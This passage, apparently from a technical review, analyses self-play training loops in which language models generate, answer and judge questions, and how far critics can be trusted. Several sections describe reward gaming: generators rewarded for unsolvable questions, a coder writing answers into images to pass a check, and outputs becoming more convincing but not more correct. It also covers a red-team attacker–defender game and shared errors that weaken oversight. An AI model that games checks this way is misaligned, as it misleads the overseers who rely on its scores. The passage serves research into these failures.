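An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. Li, Jiang and colleagues chose this formula because the last improvements to a nearly perfect attempt are the hardest to make. GRPO weakens this effect because it compares critiques of the same attempt, so the first score is the same for all of them and cancels out. The formula still gives extra weight to differences between high revised scores. For example, if three critiques lead to revised scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 counts for 63% as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 25% if the reward were a simple difference in scores.

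The table shows the final scores of Qwen3-4B after ordinary GRPO, after training with a frozen critic, and after training with a critic that also learned.

| | Shopping | Household | Experiments | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.57 |
| Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.55 |
| Trained critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.85 |

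Freezing the critic lowered the average by 8.3 points. (The paper gives 9.25, which doesn't match its scores.) On the simulated experiments, the model with the frozen critic scored over ten points below ordinary GRPO. Li, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the answerer followed irrelevant advice, which made errors worse over long tasks.

These scores alone don't establish that the critic went stale. The critic starts as the same model as the answerer, so freezing it from the start also means it never learns to criticise. The shopping results over time are better evidence, because the frozen critic looked strong early on and fell behind later, as one would expect if its advice had lost its value.

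The trained critic's advice changed to suit the answerer. On the shopping tasks, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while precise comments on particular errors rose from 13% to 42%. The improvement didn't come from extra attempts alone, which *Reward Engine* raises as a possibility for critique methods in general. Late in training, second attempts at shopping tasks scored 7.5 points higher than first attempts when the answerer received a critique, and 0.2 points higher when it didn't. Training took 11% to 25% longer than with GRPO.

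ECHO needs a reliable score for every attempt because the critic learns from changes in that score. If the scoring system rewards the wrong thing, the critic learns to give advice that exploits that flaw. The method can't directly handle eulogies or resignation letters, which have no reliable scoring system.

### J-Zero: pairs with a known order

The J-Zero system of Chu and colleagues trains a critic for such tasks. The generator writes requests that a user might make, most of them for writing, advice or explanation, with about one in six involving mathematics or logic. The critic is a reward model that gives each answer a number, which the system converts to a score between 0 and 1. Each round has three stages:

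1. The generator trains for five steps. A request earns 1 minus the average score of the answers to it, minus a repetition penalty like R-Zero's, so the generator learns to write requests that the answerer handles badly.
2. The generator writes a larger set of requests. The system keeps those on which the answers' scores vary most, and the answerer trains on them for 15 steps to earn higher scores.
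3. The critic trains for eight steps on pairs of answers to requests held back from the earlier stages.

As with other linear difficulty rewards, the generator would get the highest reward for an impossible request. But the answers to that request would all get about equally low scores, so the second stage would probably drop it.

The critic learns through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It turns a difference in scores into a probability:

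P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

loss = −ln P(the preferred answer is better)

These are the critic's raw scores, before the conversion. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with larger adjustments for pairs that the critic ranks in the wrong order.

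Training the critic still requires labels for which answer in each pair is better. Using the critic's own scores as labels would only reinforce its existing judgments, so Chu and colleagues label the pairs by how the answers were made.

In half of the pairs, the answerer and the generator respond to the same request, and the answerer's response is always labelled as better. Both began as copies of one model, but only the answerer has been trained to answer requests well. In the other half, the generator splits the request into three to five simpler tasks, the answerer does each one, and the generator combines the results. This combined answer is labelled as better than one the answerer wrote in a single attempt. For a request about a week in Paris with two children, the tasks covered transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The combined answer is meant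 to give the critic an example that is better than what the answerer can yet write in a single attempt.

Both kinds of label are assumptions about which answer is usually better. Chu and colleagues tested them by having another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in both orders, and dropped the ties. In the first round, Claude preferred the answerer's response to the generator's in 87.9% of pairs. The share later fell to about 66%, which they attribute to harder requests that both models struggled with.

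Claude preferred the combined answers in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, but they later won roughly 70–80%. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a task helps only once the answerer can do the parts reliably.

They describe the two kinds of pair as complementary because one is reliable early and the other late. But the system uses equal numbers of both from the start. Only about 55% of the first-round labels matched Claude's judgments, barely better than chance. The critic probably withstood the errors because it trained on few pairs per round and was already good at judging.

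The labels also depend partly on the critic. The answerer was trained to earn high scores from this critic, so its responses contain the features the critic rewards, including any bad habits. Labelling those responses as better can train the critic to reward the same features more strongly. Results on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, suggest that this didn't happen to a damaging degree. The critic's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the loop. It improved most on pairs in which the better response was written more plainly than the worse one, from 85.1% to 89.9%. If the critic had come to favour polished writing more, its accuracy on these pairs should have fallen.

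### What J-Zero gained, and what it started with

Chu and colleagues tested the trained models on 11 verifiable benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and general reasoning, and on three benchmarks of open-ended work, which other language models judged. They also trained R-Zero from the same base models for comparison.

| | Qwen3-4B, verifiable | Qwen3-4B, open-ended | Qwen3-8B, verifiable | Qwen3-8B, open-ended |
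|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero, frozen critic | 52.72 | 16.37 | – | – |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

J-Zero raised the smaller model's scores by 9.47 and 11.23 points and the larger model's by 7.88 and 10.18. About two-thirds of the smaller model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. The smaller model improved much less on Arena-Hard, a more difficult test, where it still won less than 5% of comparisons.

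With a frozen critic, the smaller model ended 1.66 points lower on verifiable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones than it did in the full system. The two versions stayed close for three rounds, then the frozen version levelled off while the full system kept improving through the tenth. Chu and colleagues conclude that the answerer had reached the limit of what the fixed critic could distinguish. This fits the idea that a critic needs to keep learning, though the frozen version still achieved 82% of the full system's improvement on verifiable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones.

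The choice of critic also made a large difference by itself. With a frozen 8-billion-parameter critic, the open-ended score was 16.37. When Chu and colleagues replaced it with a similar frozen critic with 3 billion parameters, the score was 19.58. That 3.21-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from training the larger critic. Training the smaller critic raised the score to 22.33, higher than the full system's result with the larger critic.

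The phrase "from Zero Data" in J-Zero's full title would be more accurate as "no new data during the loop". The loop uses no outside questions, answers or labels once it is running, but the critic starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data that people and AI systems curated together. The critic scored 92.6% on RM-Bench before the loop began, and the loop added 1.3 points. Much of what the answerer learned about good writing could therefore have come from that earlier preference data, especially since a frozen copy of the critic produced most of the gains.

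Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they started from an existing reward model. They suggest that one base model could fill all three roles if the critic wrote out its judgments, as it does in Multi-Agent Evolve, but they have not tested this in J-Zero.

The largest generator, answerer and critic tested in J-Zero each had 8 billion parameters, and none of the models tested had already been trained to reason at length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, gained much less, improving by 1.89 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones. In the main experiments, the critic was at least as large as the answerer and had far more training in judging. A developer of a much larger model might not have such a critic, and J-Zero has not yet been tried with an answerer that starts out stronger than its critic.

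## Running all three roles together, and what improves

J-Zero gives each role its own weights and starts with a critic that already judges well. In Multi-Agent Evolve, Chen and colleagues instead train one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write questions, answer them and judge both. They don't start with a strong critic, and no program or answer key checks the answers during training. Their results show what a loop can achieve when nearly all the training signal comes from the model itself.

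### One training step

A step has four phases, and the model gets a different prompt for each role:

1. The generator writes questions, either from scratch or by making an existing question harder. The critic rates each one for clarity and solvability, and questions rated at least 0.7 out of 1 join a pool.
2. The answerer draws questions from the pool and answers them, and the critic scores the answers.
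3. The critic draws question-answer pairs from those collected so far, writes an analysis of each and gives it a score.
4. The system calculates rewards for all three roles and updates the shared weights.

The critic's instructions are strict. Any error of fact or arithmetic limits an answer to 3 out of 10, a correct but incomplete answer gets between 4 and 7, and only a nearly flawless one gets more. An answer of 30 minutes to the tank problem should therefore score 3 at most, however well it reads. The rewards are:

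generator's reward = ⅓ × question quality + ⅓ × difficulty + ⅓ × format

answerer's reward = ½ × critic's score + ½ × format

critic's reward = format

Difficulty is 1 minus the critic's average score for five sampled answers. Format is 1 if the output contains exactly one correctly tagged question, answer or score, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 if it contains none.

The critic is not rewarded for accuracy. It gets the same reward whether it gives the answer of 30 minutes a 10 or a 2, as long as a program can find the number. Its judgment can improve only indirectly, through the weights it shares with the answerer. A model that gets better at tank problems may also get better at spotting mistakes in them, but it could equally get worse at spotting them. Chen and colleagues do not measure how often the critic's scores are right before or after training.

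Like Absolute Zero, the system compares each reward only with others for the same role:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the role) ÷ standard deviation for the role

Suppose the critic's rewards average 0.98, because its scores are nearly always well formed, and the generator's average 0.75. A question that earned 0.80 would count as a failure against a single average of, say, 0.85, but as a success against the average for questions. The rule also means that once every score is well formed, all the critic's advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing more from its own role.

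### How an unsolvable question can earn more

Like other linear rewards, the difficulty part of the generator's reward favours unsolvable questions. The quality rating is supposed to make up for this, but whether it does depends on the critic:

| | Quality | Difficulty | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair question | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Unsolvable question, critic notices | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
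| Unsolvable question, critic is unsure | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

The unsolvable question earns a higher reward than the fair one if the critic rates its quality above 0.4. At a rating of 0.5, it falls below the filter's 0.7 threshold, so the answerer never trains on it. But the generator still receives a reward of 0.83 and learns to write more questions like it.

A critic that overrates the unsolvable question can partly offset that mistake by also accepting some of the answers, because difficulty depends on its scores too. Difficulty might then fall to 0.6 and the reward to 0.70. The generator's reward is highest when the critic is lenient with questions and strict with answers.

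One of the paper's examples suggests that ambiguous questions do get high ratings. The question is which of four solutions is best for gargling with a sore throat. Two of the options are salt water with a little baking soda, in similar proportions, and the question gives little basis for choosing between them.

### The test scores

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of starting the loop. The version without outside questions began with 16 questions that the model wrote and they selected by hand. The others began with 967 questions from 14 public training sets, without the answers. In the mixed version, the generator was equally likely to modify a question from the pool or write one from scratch.

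| | Average over 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.33 |
| Fine-tuned on the 967 questions with their answers | 53.87 |
| Absolute Zero | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, no outside questions | 58.51 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, always modifying a question | 57.11 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, mixed | 59.87 |

These figures come from the third version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues posted on 30 October 2025, three days after the first. The headline gain of 4.54 points is the difference between the mixed version and the starting model.

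The comparisons in the table are weaker than they appear. Multi-Agent Evolve without outside questions beat Absolute Zero by 0.79 points, but its listed settings give 300 training steps, compared with 100 for Absolute Zero. The fine-tuned model is also a weak baseline. It trained for five passes over fewer than a thousand varied examples and ended up worse than before. Reinforcement learning on the same 967 questions, using their real answers to set the reward, would have shown how much the critic's errors reduced performance.

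The gains were also uneven. In the mixed version, scores rose from 78.2% to 93.4% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 67.8% to 79.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Scores fell from 34.7% to 30.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 85.2% to 82.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

A program graded the two programming tests, and a 70-billion-parameter language model from Nvidia graded the other 20. The Nvidia model had the reference answers, which made its task much easier than the critic's. But it graded only the text inside the answer tags, and the training rewards correct use of those tags. Before training, a model could lose marks by writing a correct answer outside the tags, so some of the improvement may come from better use of the tags.

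### What happened without each part

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the mixed version one at a time.

| | Average over 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Full mixed version | 59.87 |
| No format reward | 59.44 |
| Generator not trained | 57.90 |
| Answerer not trained | 57.79 |
| Critic not trained | 57.24 |
| No filter on question quality | 56.15 |

The filter mattered most, mainly on unfamiliar material. Removing it let bad questions into the training data, which lowered the average by only one point on the 14 tests related to the starting questions. On the other eight, the average fell from 43.96 to about 35.5, well below the model's 41.32 before any training. (The paper gives 33.14 instead of 35.5, but that doesn't fit its overall average.)

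Surprisingly, when the answerer role was not trained, the model received no reward for answering questions but still gained 2.46 points, more than half of the full improvement. This may be because the roles share weights, so practice in writing and judging questions could help with answering them. The gain could also come from better use of tags.

The two results for the critic are hard to reconcile. Leaving the critic untrained lowered the score by 2.63 points, more than leaving either of the other roles untrained. Yet the critic's only reward is for format, and removing the format reward lowered the score by just 0.43 points. Unless the researchers kept the critic's reward in the second experiment, both changes removed all of the critic's own training and should have affected it similarly. Each version has only one reported score, so differences of about two points may be partly chance.

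### Adding a planner and an answer key

*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the single shared model and added a fourth role, a planner that outlines the steps before the answerer begins. The critic rates questions and plans, and the answerer sees a plan only if the plan scores at least 0.3. A program checks the answer against an answer key or by running tests, which confines the system to mathematics and programming. The starting set was about 500 problems with human-supplied answers or tests.

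SAGE also changes the generator's reward. If the critic rates a question below 0.7, SAGE drops the difficulty part and averages only quality and format. The unsolvable question that earned 0.83 above would then earn 0.75, less than the fair question's 0.80.

This leaves another gap, because the generator writes the answer key for each new question. The system checks that the key is in a usable form but not that it is correct, and the critic rates only the question. An external program checks the answerer's answers, but the key it checks them against can be a pseudo-label. Suppose the generator writes a clear tank problem but gives the answer as 30 minutes instead of 48. An answerer that always says 48 would fail every time, and with a quality rating of 0.9 the generator would earn (0.9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.97.

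Peng and colleagues compared the systems on nine tests:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 47.6 | 55.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 39.9 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 40.5 | 48.3 | 54.4 |
| SAGE | 42.0 | 50.1 | 55.9 |

SAGE gained 1.6, 2.5 and 0.2 points. Its lead over the others is uncertain because Peng and colleagues report its results from around step 100, when its validation accuracy peaked, but trained the other two systems for 200 steps. Absolute Zero's low score on Qwen3-4B may be a mistake, because four of the six mathematics scores behind it are identical to those for the 7-billion-parameter model.

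In Peng and colleagues' tests, Multi-Agent Evolve changed the three models' averages by +0.1, +0.7 and −1.3 points, far less than the 4.54-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported. The choice of tests explains much of the gap. Six of Peng and colleagues' nine tests are also among Chen and colleagues' 22, and on those six Chen and colleagues' figures show an average gain of only 0.6 points. Most of their improvement came from reading comprehension and general knowledge, not from mathematics or code. However, the comparison is not fully independent. Five of the scores for the 3-billion-parameter model match the published ones after rounding, so Peng and colleagues may have copied them instead of training the model again.

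SAGE's results on shared weights also differ from Chen and colleagues'. Without training in the answerer role, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell below its starting point, to 38.2. Practice in the other roles did not help it answer mathematics and programming questions.

### Drawing the pictures as well

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and produces the practice images inside the loop. It starts with three copies of one model and trains each in turn while the other two stay fixed. The first, the generator, describes a picture, such as a chart, and writes an easy question with its answer and a hard question without one. The second, the coder, writes a program that draws the picture. The third is the answerer.

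There is no critic. The easy question tests whether the chart was drawn properly, because if the answerer can't read a basic fact from it, the chart is probably bad. For the hard question, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, as in R-Zero.

After three rounds, the average score on ten tests rose from 50.2 to 53.4 for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 50.7 to 54.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 50.9 to 56.0 for Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B. Another language model graded the answers. Most of the improvement came early. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 53.5 after the first round. About a third of MiMo's gain came from one test of whether models rely on what they see, on which it rose from 55.0% to 71.3%. Li, Du and colleagues write that Qwen3-VL-8B reached 56.6 after two more rounds, but their table lists 54.5.

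The experiments also show how a loop can exploit a check. The full system limits how much of the generator's reward can come from the easy question. Without that limit, the coder increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures as text, and the final average was 52.3 instead of 54.1. Without a penalty for repeating one type of picture, the system drew more and more histograms, which are easy to render, and the average fell to 49.4, lower than before training.

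### Critics that argue with answerers

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes 2,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science from existing datasets instead of using a generator. Four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct discuss the questions. At each turn, the system randomly picks a copy to propose a solution, criticise one or score the exchange. The copies train separately, so they can become different from one another.

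The score runs from 1, for a wrong solution whose fatal mistake the criticism found, to 3, for a correct solution with an unhelpful criticism. It sets two opposing rewards:

solution's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 2

criticism's reward = (3 − score) ÷ 2

Suppose one copy answers 30 minutes and another points out the missing tap. If the scorer gives the solution a 1, the solution earns a reward of 0 and the criticism earns 1. If the scorer mistakenly gives it a 3, the wrong solution earns 1 and the correct criticism earns 0, so training discourages the criticism that could have exposed the error. The scorer earns 0 in both cases and loses a point only if its output has the wrong format.

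Xue and colleagues report maximum gains of 2.20 points when a trained copy works alone, 6.10 in debates and 19.80 in AutoGen, a system in which several models work together by exchanging messages. These results suggest that training through discussion helps most when the model later works in a group.

| | Source of the questions | What decides if an answer is right | What the critic's reward depends on |
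|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The model | The critic | Format |
| SAGE | The model | A program, with a key that the generator wrote | Format |
| MM-Zero | Two models, one of which draws the pictures | A majority vote | No critic |
| CoMAS | Existing datasets | Another copy's score | Format |

All three systems with a critic train it to produce readable scores but do not directly train it to make them accurate, so accuracy depends on chance or on shared weights. DeepSeekMath-V2 and J-Zero use more demanding methods to train critics, but these methods need expert grades or a reward model trained on earlier preferences.

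### Attack and defence

In Self-RedTeam (2025), the generator is an attacker and the answerer is a defender. Chen and colleagues describe it as a safety game between the two, with the aim of producing a safer model. In this kind of game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

In safety training, a prompt that always draws a harmful reply exposes a real weakness, whereas a mathematics question that the answerer always gets wrong may have no answer. The generator can therefore aim for the hardest prompts it can find. As with Constitutional Classifiers, training also needs harmless requests, because otherwise the answerer could avoid harmful replies by refusing everything.

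### New ability or greater reliability

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it already had. Repeated attempts help to separate the two. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can make a model more reliable on some questions while it loses the ability to solve others. Suppose a model solves one question in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But the average chance of solving a question at least once in 100 attempts falls from about 93% to 50%, because the original model had an 87% chance of solving the second question and the trained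 model has none.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on Absolute Zero, using two Qwen programming models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that training removed any ability, but there was no sign that it added any either. Chae and colleagues suspect that the variety of generated questions helped preserve the models' existing abilities.

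They also give a theoretical argument that training of this kind can't produce a solution that the original model gave zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical limit is that reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that never appears. If a correct solution turns up once in a million attempts, eight attempts will almost certainly miss it. Practice on easier questions might still make it likely enough to appear in later rounds, where training could reward it. It isn't yet known whether loops do this often enough to matter.

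Measuring success over many attempts favours models that scatter their answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, pure guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Programming problems with thorough tests are therefore better evidence.

Chae and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' next-word choices, which is lower when a model concentrates on fewer words. Entropy fell during training in both models, so each model's attempts became more alike. It fell less when the generator was frozen, and it stayed higher in the generator's role than in the answerer's. The decline fits the view that training mainly makes existing answers more reliable, but it doesn't prove this, because a model that had learned a new method would also come to use it more consistently.

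### What would make a result convincing

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are meaningless, such as random ones. The training must then bring out something the model already had, since the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Multi-Agent Evolve, SAGE and CoMAS all trained Qwen models, so higher scores alone don't show that the models learned anything from the critics' judgments.

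A comparison in CoMAS hints at the same problem. Xue and colleagues also trained a model using majority vote. Voting can't label programming tasks, so they gave those tasks dummy rewards. The model's score on MBPP, a programming test, still rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. The programming rewards can't explain that gain, but practice on mathematics, where the votes did contain information, may have carried over.

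The most useful missing experiment for Multi-Agent Evolve would replace the critic's scores with random ones and keep the questions, format rewards and number of steps the same. The experiment without format rewards shows that the model can improve without them, but not that the critic's scores are necessary. If random scores produced most of the 4.54-point improvement, that would suggest the critic's scores contributed little. Running the same experiment on a model from a different family would show whether the result depends on Qwen.

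Repeated runs matter just as much when gains are this small. In MM-Zero, the same untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% on one test in the main table and 53.5% on the same test in another table. Components also behave differently in different systems. The peaked difficulty reward did better than Absolute Zero's in the SPICE experiments, but when Chae and colleagues put it into Absolute Zero, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

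None of these controls would distinguish new ability from greater reliability. To tell them apart, a developer could collect programming problems that the original model fails in each of a thousand independent attempts, which would put its success rate on any one of them below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the trained model solved a good share of these problems within a few attempts, it would have gained something that the original could match only with far more sampling, if at all.

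## When the critic shares the answerer's mistakes

Multi-Agent Evolve uses the same weights to answer a question and to judge the answer. If the model overlooks the tap while solving the tank problem, it may well do so again while judging. If it does, it accepts the wrong answer, 30 minutes, and rejects the correct one, 48, and training makes the mistake more likely.

Random errors do less harm. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, chosen at random. Over many attempts at the tank problem, an answer of 48 earns an average reward of 0.9 and an answer of 30 earns 0.3. Training still moves the answerer towards 48, but more slowly. A shared mistake doesn't average out, because the critic repeats it whenever the same kind of question comes up. A critic with the same overall error rates could accept the wrong answer to every tank problem.

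You can't tell from a critic's accuracy alone how many of the answerer's mistakes it will accept. Suppose the critic solves each question itself, gets 80% right, and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose also that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the critic's errors are independent of the answerer's, it accepts a wrong answer only when it is also wrong (20%) and gives the same one of the ten (10%), which happens 2% of the time. If it always makes the same mistakes as the answerer, it accepts every wrong answer, even though it is still 80% accurate.

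### How often models make the same mistake

Using a critic from a different company should reduce the overlap, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

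When two models both miss a Helm question, they choose among three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choices would match 12.7% of the time and the models matched 42.3%. Pairs from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made each model. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

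Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because question writers make some wrong options tempting on purpose. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, since two models that gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong. Such mistakes make up a larger share of a very accurate model's errors, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but not why models from the same company agree more.

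Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a critic that marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each critic tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. If an answerer in a loop became more accurate than such a critic, it would start to lose reward for some of its new correct answers.

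Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Independent models would score zero. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

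Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The critics gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good critic more closely. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the critic. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate when the questions came with answer options (51% versus 41%).

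Models also learn less from models that are similar to them. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on particular tasks and used their labels to train larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models' scores rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the small models scored 79.2%. The larger models gained most where the two models had made different mistakes. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

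Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten critics. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent critics:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Ten critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent critics, which matches their estimate. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of critics would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

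Changing the type of critic doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models as judges and found that their errors were correlated too. The correlation remained with each vendor's more advanced version. The study could not determine how much of it came from similar training and how much from other causes, such as unwritten grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. Where the human labels are doubtful, some apparent shared errors may not be errors.

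### Judging what a model could not fix

A model may also judge worst on the problems it can't solve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using responses to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics questions. They had a model make four flawed versions of each response, each with a different kind of error, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each of the 2,000 flawed responses twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining what to fix and once without. It fixed the error 95.6% of the time with the comment and 86.3% without.

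In 205 cases, only the revision made with the comment fixed the error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and preferred the fixed one in just 54.6% of these cases, with ties counted as failures. When Qwen3-8B made the revisions, Gemini chose correctly in about 81% of such cases, probably because many errors that Qwen couldn't fix were still easy for Gemini. When Qwen judged its own revisions, it chose correctly in only 67.6% of those cases.

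To test the connection more directly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same flawed response on its own, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment. Some problems are harder for every model, so this difference doesn't prove that the two models share a particular blind spot. But the effect on a loop is much the same, because the critic's verdicts are least reliable where the answerer most needs correcting.

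The critic could usually recognise the errors when the responses differed in little else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had it compare each original response with a slightly altered, flawed version, and it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. The two revisions, however, differed in many other ways, and those made without the comment included more changes of style. On real conversations, the critic chose the fixed response in only 34% of the cases that Gemini 3 Flash had revised. That figure is less reliable, because the automated test of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on this data.

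### Training against a hidden answer key

Unlike these studies, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by Chenyu Zhou trained an answerer on its own verdicts. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instead of a generator. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without an answer key. Each preference pair for DPO training combined an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou ran the two-round main experiment three times with different random seeds.

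Zhou measured real progress by checking the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the correct answers. The critic never saw the correct answers and training did not use them, so the model could not learn to satisfy this check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor. The model had to answer in a compact format with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy low and gave the critic many wrong answers to judge.

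The critic's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, so most of the answers it accepted were wrong. In longer runs of five rounds, which Zhou checked on 128 questions, acceptance stayed around 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the earlier formula for the acceptance rate. Subtracting accuracy from it, and writing the true-positive rate as 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the critic rejects), gives

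gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The gap widens when the critic accepts wrong answers and narrows when it rejects correct ones. The table shows this calculation for one of the three runs, but its second column uses the average accuracy of all three.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| True-positive rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |
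| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.716 | 0.918 |
| Gap | 0.507 | 0.716 |

The acceptance rate of about 0.92 is for this run, while the 0.94 above is the average of the three runs (0.938). Training barely changed the true-positive rate but raised the false-positive rate by about 25 percentage points. Most of the gap existed before training, because the critic already accepted nearly two-thirds of wrong answers. A developer could have discovered this by testing the critic on a few hundred questions with known answers.

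The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou used the original, untrained critic to judge answers from before and after training, so a more lenient critic could not explain the change. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but the critic accepted far more of them after training. These were shorter on average than the wrong answers it accepted before, and were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

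A control experiment kept the data and the training method but rewarded answers that matched the known correct ones. The gap changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. So the inflated acceptance rate came from rewarding the critic's verdicts, not from DPO itself. Because this amount of training raised accuracy only slightly even with perfect labels, the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence about how much a bad critic reduces learning.

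### When the gap stays small

Even if the critic accepts every answer, the gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The bound is simple arithmetic, but it identifies the settings at risk. Zhou compared it with the gap after training in several of them.

| | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
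| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
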